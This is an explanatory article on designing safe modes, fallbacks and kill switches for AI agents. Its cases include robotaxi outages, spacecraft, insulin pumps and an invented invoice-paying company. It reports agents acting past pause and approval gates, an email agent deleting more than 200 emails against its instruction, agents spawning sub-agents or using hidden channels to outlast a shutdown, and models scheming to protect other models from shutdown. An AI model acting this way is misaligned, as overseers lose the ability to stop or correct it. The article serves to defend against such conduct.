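On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Instead of staying there, it moved off again to pull over, with the woman underneath it, and dragged her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*). She suffered serious injuries.

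The collision triggered the fallback most people would recommend, which was to get out of the traffic. According to Cruise's recall notice to US regulators, the software was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, and it had wrongly classified this collision as one. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and the company took its driverless fleet off the road. It also recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

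This is why the third step of the procedure includes the risk of reaching the safe state. The roadside was safer than the middle of the street, but the car had to move to get there, and its software had just misinterpreted its surroundings. When a system is in trouble, its assessment of whether another manoeuvre is safe is often unreliable.

### Waymo, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. The Edge Singapore (2026) reports that some Waymo robotaxis stalled mid-ride, stranding their passengers. The stopped cars also held up traffic on already disrupted streets.

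Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. By the company's account, published a few days later, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays a different explanation from someone in the industry, that the dead lights triggered a "minimal risk" stop on the spot. Both accounts could be true if the car is built to stay stopped until somebody answers its request.

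Asking a person is a very good fallback for one car, but if many cars ask faster than people can answer, the waiting cars can block the street. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will stand in the road for 15 minutes.

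Waymo suspended its service that evening. Its main remedy afterwards was a software update that gives the cars information about local power outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of requests the cars send to staff, which is probably more useful than hiring enough people to answer them all at peak demand.

### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

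The mass stoppage of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan is the hardest of the three to defend as a minimal risk condition. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, according to Caixin Global. Estimates of the number of stopped cars range from 80 to somewhat over 100. An AI-made digest on Caixin's page puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000, so about a tenth of the fleet may have stopped.

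The most likely trigger is a lost connection. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Tongji University professor Zhu Xichan says that so many cars stopping together pointed more to a break in communication with the company's central system than to a fault in the driving software. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) is more definite, reporting that the break triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made the cars stop where they were. This is not an official finding, and FintecDaily reported that as of early September Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes.

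The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) described some cars standing in the middle lane of ring roads with their hazard lights blinking and traffic passing on both sides. The Next Web took this to mean that the cars had not activated any emergency protocol, but if iFeng is right, the emergency protocol was to stand there.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active, customer service didn't answer, and about half an hour passed before a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. So at least one of these cars could still drive out of the lane, and had stayed there because it hadn't been instructed to move.

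In an account that FintecDaily reproduces, another passenger saw a message on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. According to iFeng, the buttons and phones in some cars brought no effective help, and traffic police had to get the passengers out. There was heavy congestion and several rear-end collisions, but police reported no injuries, which was partly luck.

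Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. On April 14 three Chinese ministries ordered companies and local authorities nationwide to carry out safety self-inspections, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Later that month the government stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, which kept companies from adding cars or cities, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Authorisations had resumed by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). In August some Wuhan residents could call a car again, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads. In late November Apollo Go was still running road tests in one district to prepare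 for a staged return to commercial service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

Two newer rules address what went wrong. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to iFeng, the draft completed in June requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy on its own when communication is unstable or remote help fails. In Shanghai, operators testing or demonstrating driverless cars must now send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. The Shanghai rule limits how long a stopped car may be left unattended, which the minimal risk condition does not.

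The draft UN rules have a similar gap. They would require manufacturers to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April, points out that they would not require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe location, or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. Wuhan fits the first case and Cruise the second. Other reporting duties would presumably cover a crash that injures someone, but if a hundred cars stopped in live lanes without an injury, they might all count as having reached the condition successfully. The rules will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

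### Safe for one, unsafe for many

No general rule such as "always pull over" or "always stop" would have been right for both Cruise's car, which should have stayed put, and Baidu's cars, which should have moved. The better response depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its connection but can still see the road should get out of the lane, while a car that has just hit something it can't identify should not move.

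In both the San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan stoppage, many robotaxis stopped at once. A single robotaxi stopped in a lane is a nuisance much like a broken-down car, and other drivers go round it until someone from the company arrives. When a hundred stop together, they block the routes that recovery crews would use, and they all need help from the same few people. They also tend to stop for a shared reason, so whatever would have helped one may have failed for all of them.

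When many cars stop at once, they can quickly overwhelm a reasonable number of remote staff. The Shanghai measures require one remote safety officer per car by default, but with approval one officer may look after three. Suppose 100 cars stop at once with 34 officers on duty, and each car takes ten minutes to sort out. The last third of the cars will wait 20 minutes before anybody looks at them. This assumes the connection still works, and in Wuhan the connection seems to have been what failed.

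The same reasoning applies to the invoice company. If a fault stops a few of its agents, the clerks can take on all their work. The clerks can process 240 invoices an hour, which is enough to cover for up to a fifth of the agents. If more than a fifth stop, the clerks have to decide which invoices are urgent, and the company needs its sorted list. "Clerks take over" therefore describes two fallbacks, and in an ordinary week the clerks practice only the easier one.

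Whether a fallback works also depends on what other companies do at the same time. If hundreds of firms run their agents on the same AI model and its provider suspends it, they will all switch to manual payment in the same hour, and any that planned to hire temporary clerks will call the same agencies. The problem is worse for trading firms, because they make an orderly exit by selling, and when many sell the same shares at once, the price drops for all of them.

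The last step of the procedure should therefore determine how many units can enter the safe state together before that state stops being safe. An organisation with a larger fleet can shrink the groups that share a network, a software version or a help desk, or give each unit a better state it can reach on its own. It can also stagger the stops, for example by letting robotaxis finish their rides or leave the main roads a few at a time.

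Stopping units in stages works only when they are still trustworthy. If the supervisor at the invoice company thinks the agents are stealing, she can't stop a fifth of them now and the rest over the afternoon, because every minute costs up to $10,000. The company should therefore size its fallback for suspected theft to cope with all the agents stopping at once.

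## What a safe mode does when it is triggered

Once an organisation has chosen a safe state, it needs a prepared way of getting there while the AI is misbehaving. The order of the steps matters. If clerks start paying invoices before anything has blocked the agents, for example, both may pay the same supplier. A complete safe-mode sequence looks like this:

1. Latch the mode, so that the AI cannot leave it.
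2. Refuse new actions.
3. Cut the AI's authority to reading or advising.
4. Settle the in-flight actions.
5. Hand control to something simpler.
6. Keep the essential service going.
7. Preserve the logs and the AI's memory.
8. Tell people what has changed.
9. Wait for a human.

Some steps can overlap. Copying the AI's memory can start immediately, provided nobody delays the block on new actions to wait for it.

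### How spacecraft do it

Engineers worked out much of this sequence for spacecraft, which nobody can visit for repairs. *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes safe mode as the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's programmed precaution for any condition that has no more specific response. The designers therefore only have to prepare one state in which the spacecraft can survive most faults, without having to foresee every fault.

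In April 2025 the Juno probe went into safe mode twice around one close pass of Jupiter. Each time it rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. A spacecraft can suspend its science work as long as it keeps its power, temperature and radio link. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that the Cassini probe at Saturn likewise sent back only engineering and health data while it waited for mission controllers.

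Mission planners expect to lose time this way. A spacecraft has about a 60% chance of entering safe mode at least once within 200 days, according to a study of 240 safe-mode events described in *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), on the engineer Gereshes' blog. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) used JPL's data to model how often these events occur and how long recovery takes, so that planners can schedule time for them. A company that runs agents could do the same for its own safe mode, which would make managers less reluctant to use it.

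A safe mode can also have faults of its own. After four events on the orbiter in 2009, engineers found that further ones could expose a vulnerability, and they kept science on hold while they developed protection against it, according to JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009).

Unlike most businesses, a spacecraft can often pause its work for days without harm. It also has nothing on board that might try to get out of safe mode.

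### Taking authority away

A *latched* mode stays on until somebody deliberately releases it, like a tripped circuit breaker. Without a latch, the AI would regain control every time an intermittent fault cleared. The latch has to be stored where the AI cannot change it. An instruction in the agent's conversation is not enough, because the agent can lose it. Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to ask before acting. Many companies also use software that restarts crashed programs, and it could bring agents back with full authority unless they have to check the latch when they start.

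AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends cutting an agent off from a failing service and testing the connection again at intervals, such as every 30 seconds. This kind of automatic recovery makes sense when a database is down, but not when people distrust the AI itself, because a misbehaving agent can pass a connection test.

The block on new actions also belongs outside the agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five let developers require human approval before an action. In all five, if an agent started two actions in the same step and one needed approval, the other took effect while the human was still deciding. In all six frameworks, an action could also take effect after the operator had seen the run reported as cancelled.

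When Khan ran real language models on unmodified frameworks, actions got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had written the tasks to make this possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap did no harm. Khan's remedy is a small separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. An invoice company would most obviously put this program at its connection to the bank.

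After the block, the safe mode still lets the AI do a few things, typically reading and advising. This saves people work, but even read-only access carries a risk. An agent that can read confidential files and open web pages can leak the files by putting their contents into a web address. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval for anything that writes data would have caught the harmful action in 18 of the runs. A guard that also treated web requests as possible leaks would have caught it in all 29. A read-only safe mode should therefore also give the AI no way to send anything out.

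### Settling what the AI has begun

When a safe mode is triggered, a payment in progress may not have left the company yet, or the bank may have already confirmed it. Payments that have been sent but not confirmed are harder to handle. The bank may have paid and its reply been lost, or the order may never have arrived. Resending the order would pay the supplier twice if the bank had already paid, but not resending it would leave the supplier unpaid if the order never arrived.

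*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation in simulated business software. The remote system carried out the agent's action, but the agent received an error. Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise have completed. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A stronger commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 66%, so better models don't necessarily solve the problem.

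The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies one intended action. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt, and the bank records the keys it has received, so a repeated request returns the first result instead of moving money again. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

Keys work only if the receiving system honours them. In the main experiment, three of the twelve services did, so keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%. In a follow-up with two commercial models, the researchers made all twelve services honour keys, and the agents recovered in 97% of cases and duplicated nothing. Sah and colleagues derived their keys from the task and the contents of the request, so two identical requests within a task counted as one. A company that receives two genuine $500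 invoices from the same supplier should therefore include the invoice number in the key, or it will pay only one of them.

If the other side doesn't support keys, the sender should check what happened before resending. On four multi-step tasks, checking first raised recovery from 43% to 75%. When a fault occurred halfway through a change, retrying recovered none of the cases, with or without keys, and checking first recovered only 26%.

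Other actions need reversing. A *compensating transaction* offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. In a *saga*, a technique that the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, each step has a planned compensation. Suppose an agent reserves money in a budget, orders a payment, marks the invoice paid and emails the supplier. To undo this, the system works backwards. It emails a correction, marks the invoice unpaid, asks the bank to recall the money and releases the budget. But any of these compensations may fail. The supplier may already have acted on the first email, and the bank may not get the money back.

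A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state that operators can restore. Checkpoints suit things the organisation fully controls, but restoring one can also erase legitimate work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent and then a second writer edit the same file. Restoring the whole file from its earlier copy removed both sets of changes. Merging the versions preserved the second writer's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

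Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions. If operators return an agent to a moment before it made a payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again. Khan found a similar fault in LangGraph, one of the six frameworks. When a step resumed after pausing for approval, the agent repeated anything it had done in that step before the pause.

### What nobody can undo

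Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have a full record of how it was before, the person or agent restoring it must be able to do so without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

A message sent to an outsider can never meet the last condition, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it. A payment fails the second condition because getting the money back depends on other people. Deleting data without a backup leaves nothing to restore. Physical actions are often irreversible too. Nobody can remove an injected dose of insulin from the body, although eating sugar can compensate for it.

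Such actions are common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 that did more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the level for actions that are hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts. Sufi's own AI-assisted review of 148 tools matched the draft rating for only 75 and gave 67 a higher one, so the drafts may overstate how much people can undo.

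An organisation should therefore deal with these actions before a safe mode is needed, by delaying them or requiring approval. Once the agent has carried one out, the safe mode can only limit the consequences.

### Undo for language-model agents

There is still little research on undo for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), this is because developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the world. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, saves a version of an agent's entire long-term memory at every change but does not try to undo effects on other companies' systems.

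Since 2025, several projects have also tried to undo actions. SagaLLM plans compensating actions when it sets up a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails, according to *POLAR* (2026). In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Their system records every change and undoes the most recent one first. It refuses any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

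STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo its failed attempts and retry. It solved only 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had one attempt. The samples are small, but the difference has a convincing explanation, since a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's context and working files together, so that the agent could return to an earlier point with a note about what had gone wrong. This raised the success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62% to 88%. When the researchers restored the context but not the files, success dropped to 44%, well below the rate for agents that never rewound. An agent whose memory doesn't match its surroundings can do worse than one that just carries on. The system cannot reverse network requests or anything else outside the agent's working files.

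Another approach is to hold back irreversible actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make refundable bookings immediately but holds its emails and money transfers until the whole job is ready to be made final. In one test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not go out and sent all 500 that should. When the researchers made 30% of the agents' tool calls fail, Atomix completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. But replaying from a checkpoint reached 53%, and with only 30 tasks that difference could easily be chance. Atomix also relies on developers to classify each action correctly beforehand.

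Most of these results measure whether a cooperative agent can finish its work after a mistake, but a safe mode may have to clean up after an agent that nobody trusts. AgentRewind lets the agent choose how far back to go, which would be unwise with an untrusted agent. The undo component in STRATUS works through the recorded changes in order. Chen and colleagues call it "arguably not intelligent", which is an advantage for a safe mode.

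### Handing control to something simpler

Some processes need a controller at every moment, so removing the AI without a replacement would be dangerous. The *Simplex architecture*, which engineers have used for more than two decades, provides a replacement. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple controller designed for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

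The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server room must not exceed 30°C. Bad commands can heat it by half a degree a minute, and the simple controller needs four minutes to stop the rise. If the monitor checks once a minute, the room may heat up for five minutes after crossing the switching point, so the limit for switching is 27.5°C. In general:

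**switching point = limit − rate of change × (checking interval + recovery time)**

The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex system may propose actions, but it may carry them out only while the monitor allows it. The simple controller also shouldn't be a second copy of the AI, because learned components often share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. AWS suggests replacing an unavailable language model with a smaller one from the same family. That is reasonable during an outage, but much less so when the model's behaviour caused the switch.

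*GURU* (2026) extends Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work, with a rules engine deciding when validated calculation software should take over. In less technical work, the boundary that the monitor should watch is hard to write down. A monitor can check a temperature against a clear limit, but a $500 payment to a thief looks much like any other $500 payment. For many agents, the trigger will therefore have to come from people or from checks against outside records, even if the replacement software is simple and reliable.

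### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centre cooling system is an early industrial example of the same idea. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff, and by 2018 its successor was applying the settings itself. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the AI took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the data centre. There, the local control system checked the choice against its own safety limits before carrying it out.

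If the AI broke the safety limits, control passed automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators could also take control from the AI at any time. The plant then ran on the same kind of fixed rules that the industry already used. The designers also restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, which made the system safer but saved less energy.

The improvement in energy efficiency nevertheless rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Switching to the rules would then give up a larger gain, so an operator who was unsure about an alarm had more reason to wait. Other organisations should expect the same pressure as their AI improves. Gamble and Gao gave no figures on how often the failover ran or how well it worked, so their account is evidence of a sensible design but not of its performance.

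DeepMind and Google later tried the approach outside Google's data centres. In 2022 they reported trials at two facilities with the cooling company Trane Technologies. The trials saved about 9% of the energy at one facility and about 13% at the other.

### Insulin pumps

Automated insulin systems provide much better data on fallbacks because their users switch to manual mode so often. A sensor measures the wearer's glucose, and software adjusts the pump. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* describes a trial with children and adolescents. The pump was set to return to its preprogrammed dose within 30 minutes if the sensor reading or the phone running the software became unavailable, without needing a message from the part that had failed.

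Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps have an intermediate stage called "safe basal", in which the pump can deliver a background dose for a limited time before it leaves automatic mode. If nobody fixes the problem in that time, the user has to manage the dose in manual mode.

| Study | Exits from automatic mode, per user per week | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adolescents on an earlier system | 8.4 in the first two weeks, then 4.2 | The rate stayed stable for the rest of the year |
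| Trial of the MiniMed advanced system | 1.2 | About 25% of exits happened overnight |
| 4,120 everyday users of the MiniMed 780G | 0.9 | Users started 0.5 and the system 0.4 |

The rows come from *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*. The users differed in age and experience, so better technology may explain only part of the fall. Even at the lowest rate, a typical user leaves automatic mode about 47 times a year. In both later studies, users still spent about 94% of their time in automatic mode.

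*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart* lists 1,194 exits from automatic mode on an older MiniMed model, the 670G. High glucose caused 30% of them, and 28% happened because the system had spent too long at its highest or lowest automatic dose. Users caused 15%, and the rest had no identified reason. The older system therefore often handed over when the patient's glucose was already hard to control. In the trial of the advanced system, the most common reasons were that the user had switched automatic mode off, had not calibrated the sensor in time or had let it expire. Patients can fix these problems more easily.

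In more than 20,000 days of use, the trial recorded no cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that too little insulin can cause. This is good evidence that people can fall back often without serious harm when the pump keeps delivering insulin and they know how to take over.

### Records, notices and waiting

Investigators need to know what the agents did and what information they had at the time. The company should copy the agents' context, pending requests and tool records to storage that the agents cannot change. Staff can destroy this evidence if they clean up first, for instance by correcting a wrong account number without saving the original. Logs also need consistent times and payment references so that investigators can match an agent's request to the bank's record of it.

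People also have to know that the AI has lost its authority. AWS warns against fallbacks that quietly give users a worse service. In Wuhan, the taxi app kept showing trips as active while the cars stood still. Staff need more detail than customers, especially about checks the AI was making that nobody makes now. If the agents normally caught duplicate invoices, the clerks must be told that this check has stopped before they start paying.

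Then the system waits for a human with the authority to decide what happens next. The safe mode has to last at least as long as that person takes to arrive. If nobody comes in time, the system should move to a more restricted level rather than return to normal. Deciding when to restore the AI's authority is a separate step that needs its own tests.

### The invoice case

The invented invoice company shows how the steps fit together. Its agents pay 1,200 invoices an hour, or 20 a minute, at an average of $500 each. Fifteen percent of the invoices are urgent, and each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 invoices an hour by hand.

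A supervisor finds that some payments have gone to the wrong accounts and triggers the safe mode. The gate at the bank connection latches and refuses new orders from the agents. At that moment, 40 payments worth $20,000, about two minutes' work, are still being processed.

| State of the payments | Number | Value | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent to the bank | 25 | $12,500 | Holds them until a clerk has checked the account numbers |
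| Sent but not confirmed | 12 | $6,000 | Asks the bank about each one and does not resend it |
| Sent to the wrong payee | 3 | $1,500 | Asks the bank to recall the money |

Suppose the bank replies that 10 of the 12 unconfirmed payments went through. If the agents had sent all 12 again, the company would have paid those 10 suppliers twice, which would have cost it $5,000. The clerks put the other two payments back in the queue. They also check where the 10 payments went, since some may have gone to wrong accounts as well.

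The three recalls may fail, and the company owes the real suppliers either way. Their invoices also go back in the queue, so the suppliers don't have to wait for the bank. If none of the money comes back, the company loses $1,500 on these three payments, plus whatever the agents misdirected before the supervisor noticed.

From then on, the company pays only urgent invoices, which arrive at 180 an hour. That takes nine clerks and leaves three to settle the in-flight payments. The other 1,020 invoices an hour have to wait. To save the clerks some reading, the agents may still read invoices and suggest which ones are urgent, but they don't decide who gets paid. A simple program checks their suggestions against the due dates and adds any urgent invoices they missed, and the clerks take account numbers from the company's own supplier list, never from the agents.

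### Levels between normal running and full shutdown

This safe mode is one of several ways to reduce an AI's authority. A company can prepare a range of levels and choose one that fits the problem.

| Level | What the invoice agents may do | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Pay invoices within their usual limits | Nobody has a reason to distrust them |
| Tighter limits | Pay only established suppliers, up to a low amount | The fault affects a known kind of payment |
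| Approval first | Prepare payments that clerks check and release | The agents are mostly right, and clerks have time to check |
| Advice only | Read and sort invoices, with no access to the bank | People can spot bad advice or do without it |
| Isolation | Run on copied data, with no connection to real work | Engineers need to study the fault |
| Full shutdown | Nothing | Any further operation is too risky |

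At this level, where clerks must approve each payment, the agents also need to prepare fewer payments. At 1,200 an hour, each of the 12 clerks would have to approve one every 36 seconds, although they normally take three minutes to pay an invoice by hand. They would soon approve most payments without checking them.

The supervisor can skip levels. If she suspects theft and the company is losing up to $10,000 a minute, spending five minutes on each level could cost $50,000 per level. She should go straight to a level that cuts off the agents' access to money, and restore their authority later if the problem turns out to be small.

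### When the AI must not run at all

A safe mode works only if its limits hold against the particular AI and everything the AI is still allowed to do is harmless. If the organisation seriously doubts either condition, it should choose a full shutdown.

The limits may fail if an attacker controls the machine that enforces them, or if the agents have already found a way round the gate. The agents can then still act even though the screen says "advice only". The limits may also fail when nobody knows which passwords or connections the agents have obtained, because the company can't tell what it has failed to block.

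In other cases the limits hold, but the work the system is still allowed to do can cause harm. An agent searching for security flaws in the company's software does harm if a thief can read its results. An adviser that has learned to mislead the clerks can cause wrong payments without any access to the bank. Even isolation is unsuitable if engineers cannot be sure that the test machine is disconnected.

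Sometimes the AI works as designed but conditions have moved outside what it was designed for. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a set of British guidelines, recommends turning the dosing algorithm off for hospital patients who are unwell, because their insulin needs can change quickly from day to day. The pump stays on in manual mode, and the patient and the diabetes team adjust the settings.

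If the company can copy the agents' memory in a few seconds while keeping them from acting, it should do so before shutting them down fully. Otherwise it should stop them immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

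## Building a full shutdown that works

When an AI system pays an invoice or deletes an email, the language model only writes a request, and an ordinary program carries it out using whatever accounts and passwords the program has. Perez points out that people can therefore stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, regardless of what the model writes. A full shutdown should act on the program and everything it has started. Telling the model to stop may help, but the shutdown should not depend on it.

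### The OpenClaw email case

Summer Yue of Meta ran into this difference in February 2026. Her agent, OpenClaw, ran on a computer in another room, and she messaged it from her phone. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks. When Yue connected it to her main inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

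The size of the main inbox probably made the software condense the conversation and lose her instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The test inbox may have been too small to fill it, in which case weeks of good behaviour there didn't show what the agent would do when the window was full.

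Nothing the Meta AI director sent from her phone stopped the agent. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it kept going until she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she ended the programs running on the computer itself.

Her messages reached only the model, and she needed a way to reach the program from her phone. That could have been a remote command to end the program, or a page at her email provider where she could withdraw the agent's access. She would have had to set up either one beforehand.

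A remote control also has to keep strangers out. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet in a quick search, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Anyone who reached a badly configured page could read every password and digital key the agent used. A thief who has copied them can keep using them after the owner ends the program, so the owner must also change them.

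### Where to cut

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible cut-offs into levels, from chips and buildings up to the software and network connections that an AI system acts through. They call whoever has technical control of the switch at each level the "intervention owner". This party may be neither the company that built the AI nor the one that uses it. The table applies the idea to agents like the invoice company's. The speeds are rough estimates.

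| Cut-off point | Who usually holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it breaks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | Whoever administers the machine | Seconds | Unsaved work and the agent's working memory | Sub-agents and copies on other machines |
| Program that launches agents | The company using the agents | Seconds, but only for new agents | Harmless jobs it also launches | Agents already running, and jobs in other schedulers |
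| Credentials | The company, or the service that issued them | Seconds to hours, depending on how long old passes stay valid | Other software that shares the login | Copied or forgotten passwords |
| Tools | The company, or the tool's provider, such as a bank | The next time an agent calls the tool | Staff who use the same connection | Other routes to the same result |
| Network | The company's network team or its cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Monitoring, remote access and the delivery of logs | Whatever the agent can still do inside the isolated part |
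| Servers and their power | The company, a cloud provider or a data centre | Seconds to minutes, once someone reaches the operator | Everything else on the machine, and possibly the logs | Copies on other servers |
| Chips | Chip makers, data-centre owners or regulators | A minute to months, under proposed licences | All other work on the same chips | Chips without the mechanism |

None of these cut-offs recalls an order an agent has already sent, and each leaves something running. An agent can start sub-agents to share its work, and if they are separate programs, stopping the original agent does not stop them. The agent may also have scheduled a job for six the next morning, when nobody is watching. A backup site or a forgotten test system may hold another copy of the agents with passwords that still work.

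Most of these gaps come from poor record-keeping, which a company can fix in advance. The program that launches the agents can record each agent, which agent started it, and every job it has scheduled. Each agent can also have its own credentials, which matters most for the fallback. If the clerks and the agents share a bank login, revoking it stops the agents but also locks out the clerks who are supposed to take over.

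A company that rents its model from a provider can also cancel its access. The agents then receive no new decisions, although their programs may still carry out the ones they have. The provider can stop the model from answering anyone, but that cuts off its other customers too, and the company's own programs still keep running.

The invoice company would do best to combine several cut-offs in a fixed order:

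1. Refuse all the agents' payments at the bank connection.
2. Switch off the launching program and every scheduler.
3. Revoke the agents' passwords and their access to the model.
4. End the agents' processes on every server on the company's list.
5. Watch for anything still running.

Blocking payments first limits the loss while staff work through the other steps. They have to stop the launching program before they end the agents' processes, because otherwise it may replace agents as fast as people end them. Cutting the power should come last, if the company does it at all, because it can destroy or corrupt the logs.

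People tend to skip the last step, which is to verify that the intervention worked. Feldgoise and colleagues ask how anyone will do this. An empty list of processes is weak evidence because it covers only the servers the company knew about. If a request reaches the bank connection with a revoked password, a copy is running somewhere else. Staff should also look for channels between agents. According to Perez, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, which nobody had thought of as something to cut.

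### Keeping the switch independent

A kill switch has to be outside the AI and its reasoning. That rules out stop commands in the conversation, as Yue found, and a stop function inside the agent's own program if the agent can edit that program. MuleSoft's product meets this requirement because it blocks credentials. According to Axios, the company says its kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". A buyer should still check whether the agents have other credentials that the product doesn't cover.

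The switch should also share no component with the AI. This is hard because companies save money by running everything on the same systems. The record that triggers a stop may be in a database the agents can write to. If the supervisor logs in through the same identity service as the agents, she cannot reach the switch when that service fails. Runaway agents may flood the network that carries the stop command. For every part of the switch, engineers should ask whether the AI could change it, and whether the fault that made the AI misbehave could also disable it.

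An AI model should not control another model's shutdown switch. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did this for a model it had a history of good interactions with. The researchers had not told the models that finishing a task was important. These were staged tests, but the precaution takes little effort. An AI monitor can raise the alarm, and a person or a fixed rule can trigger the shutdown.

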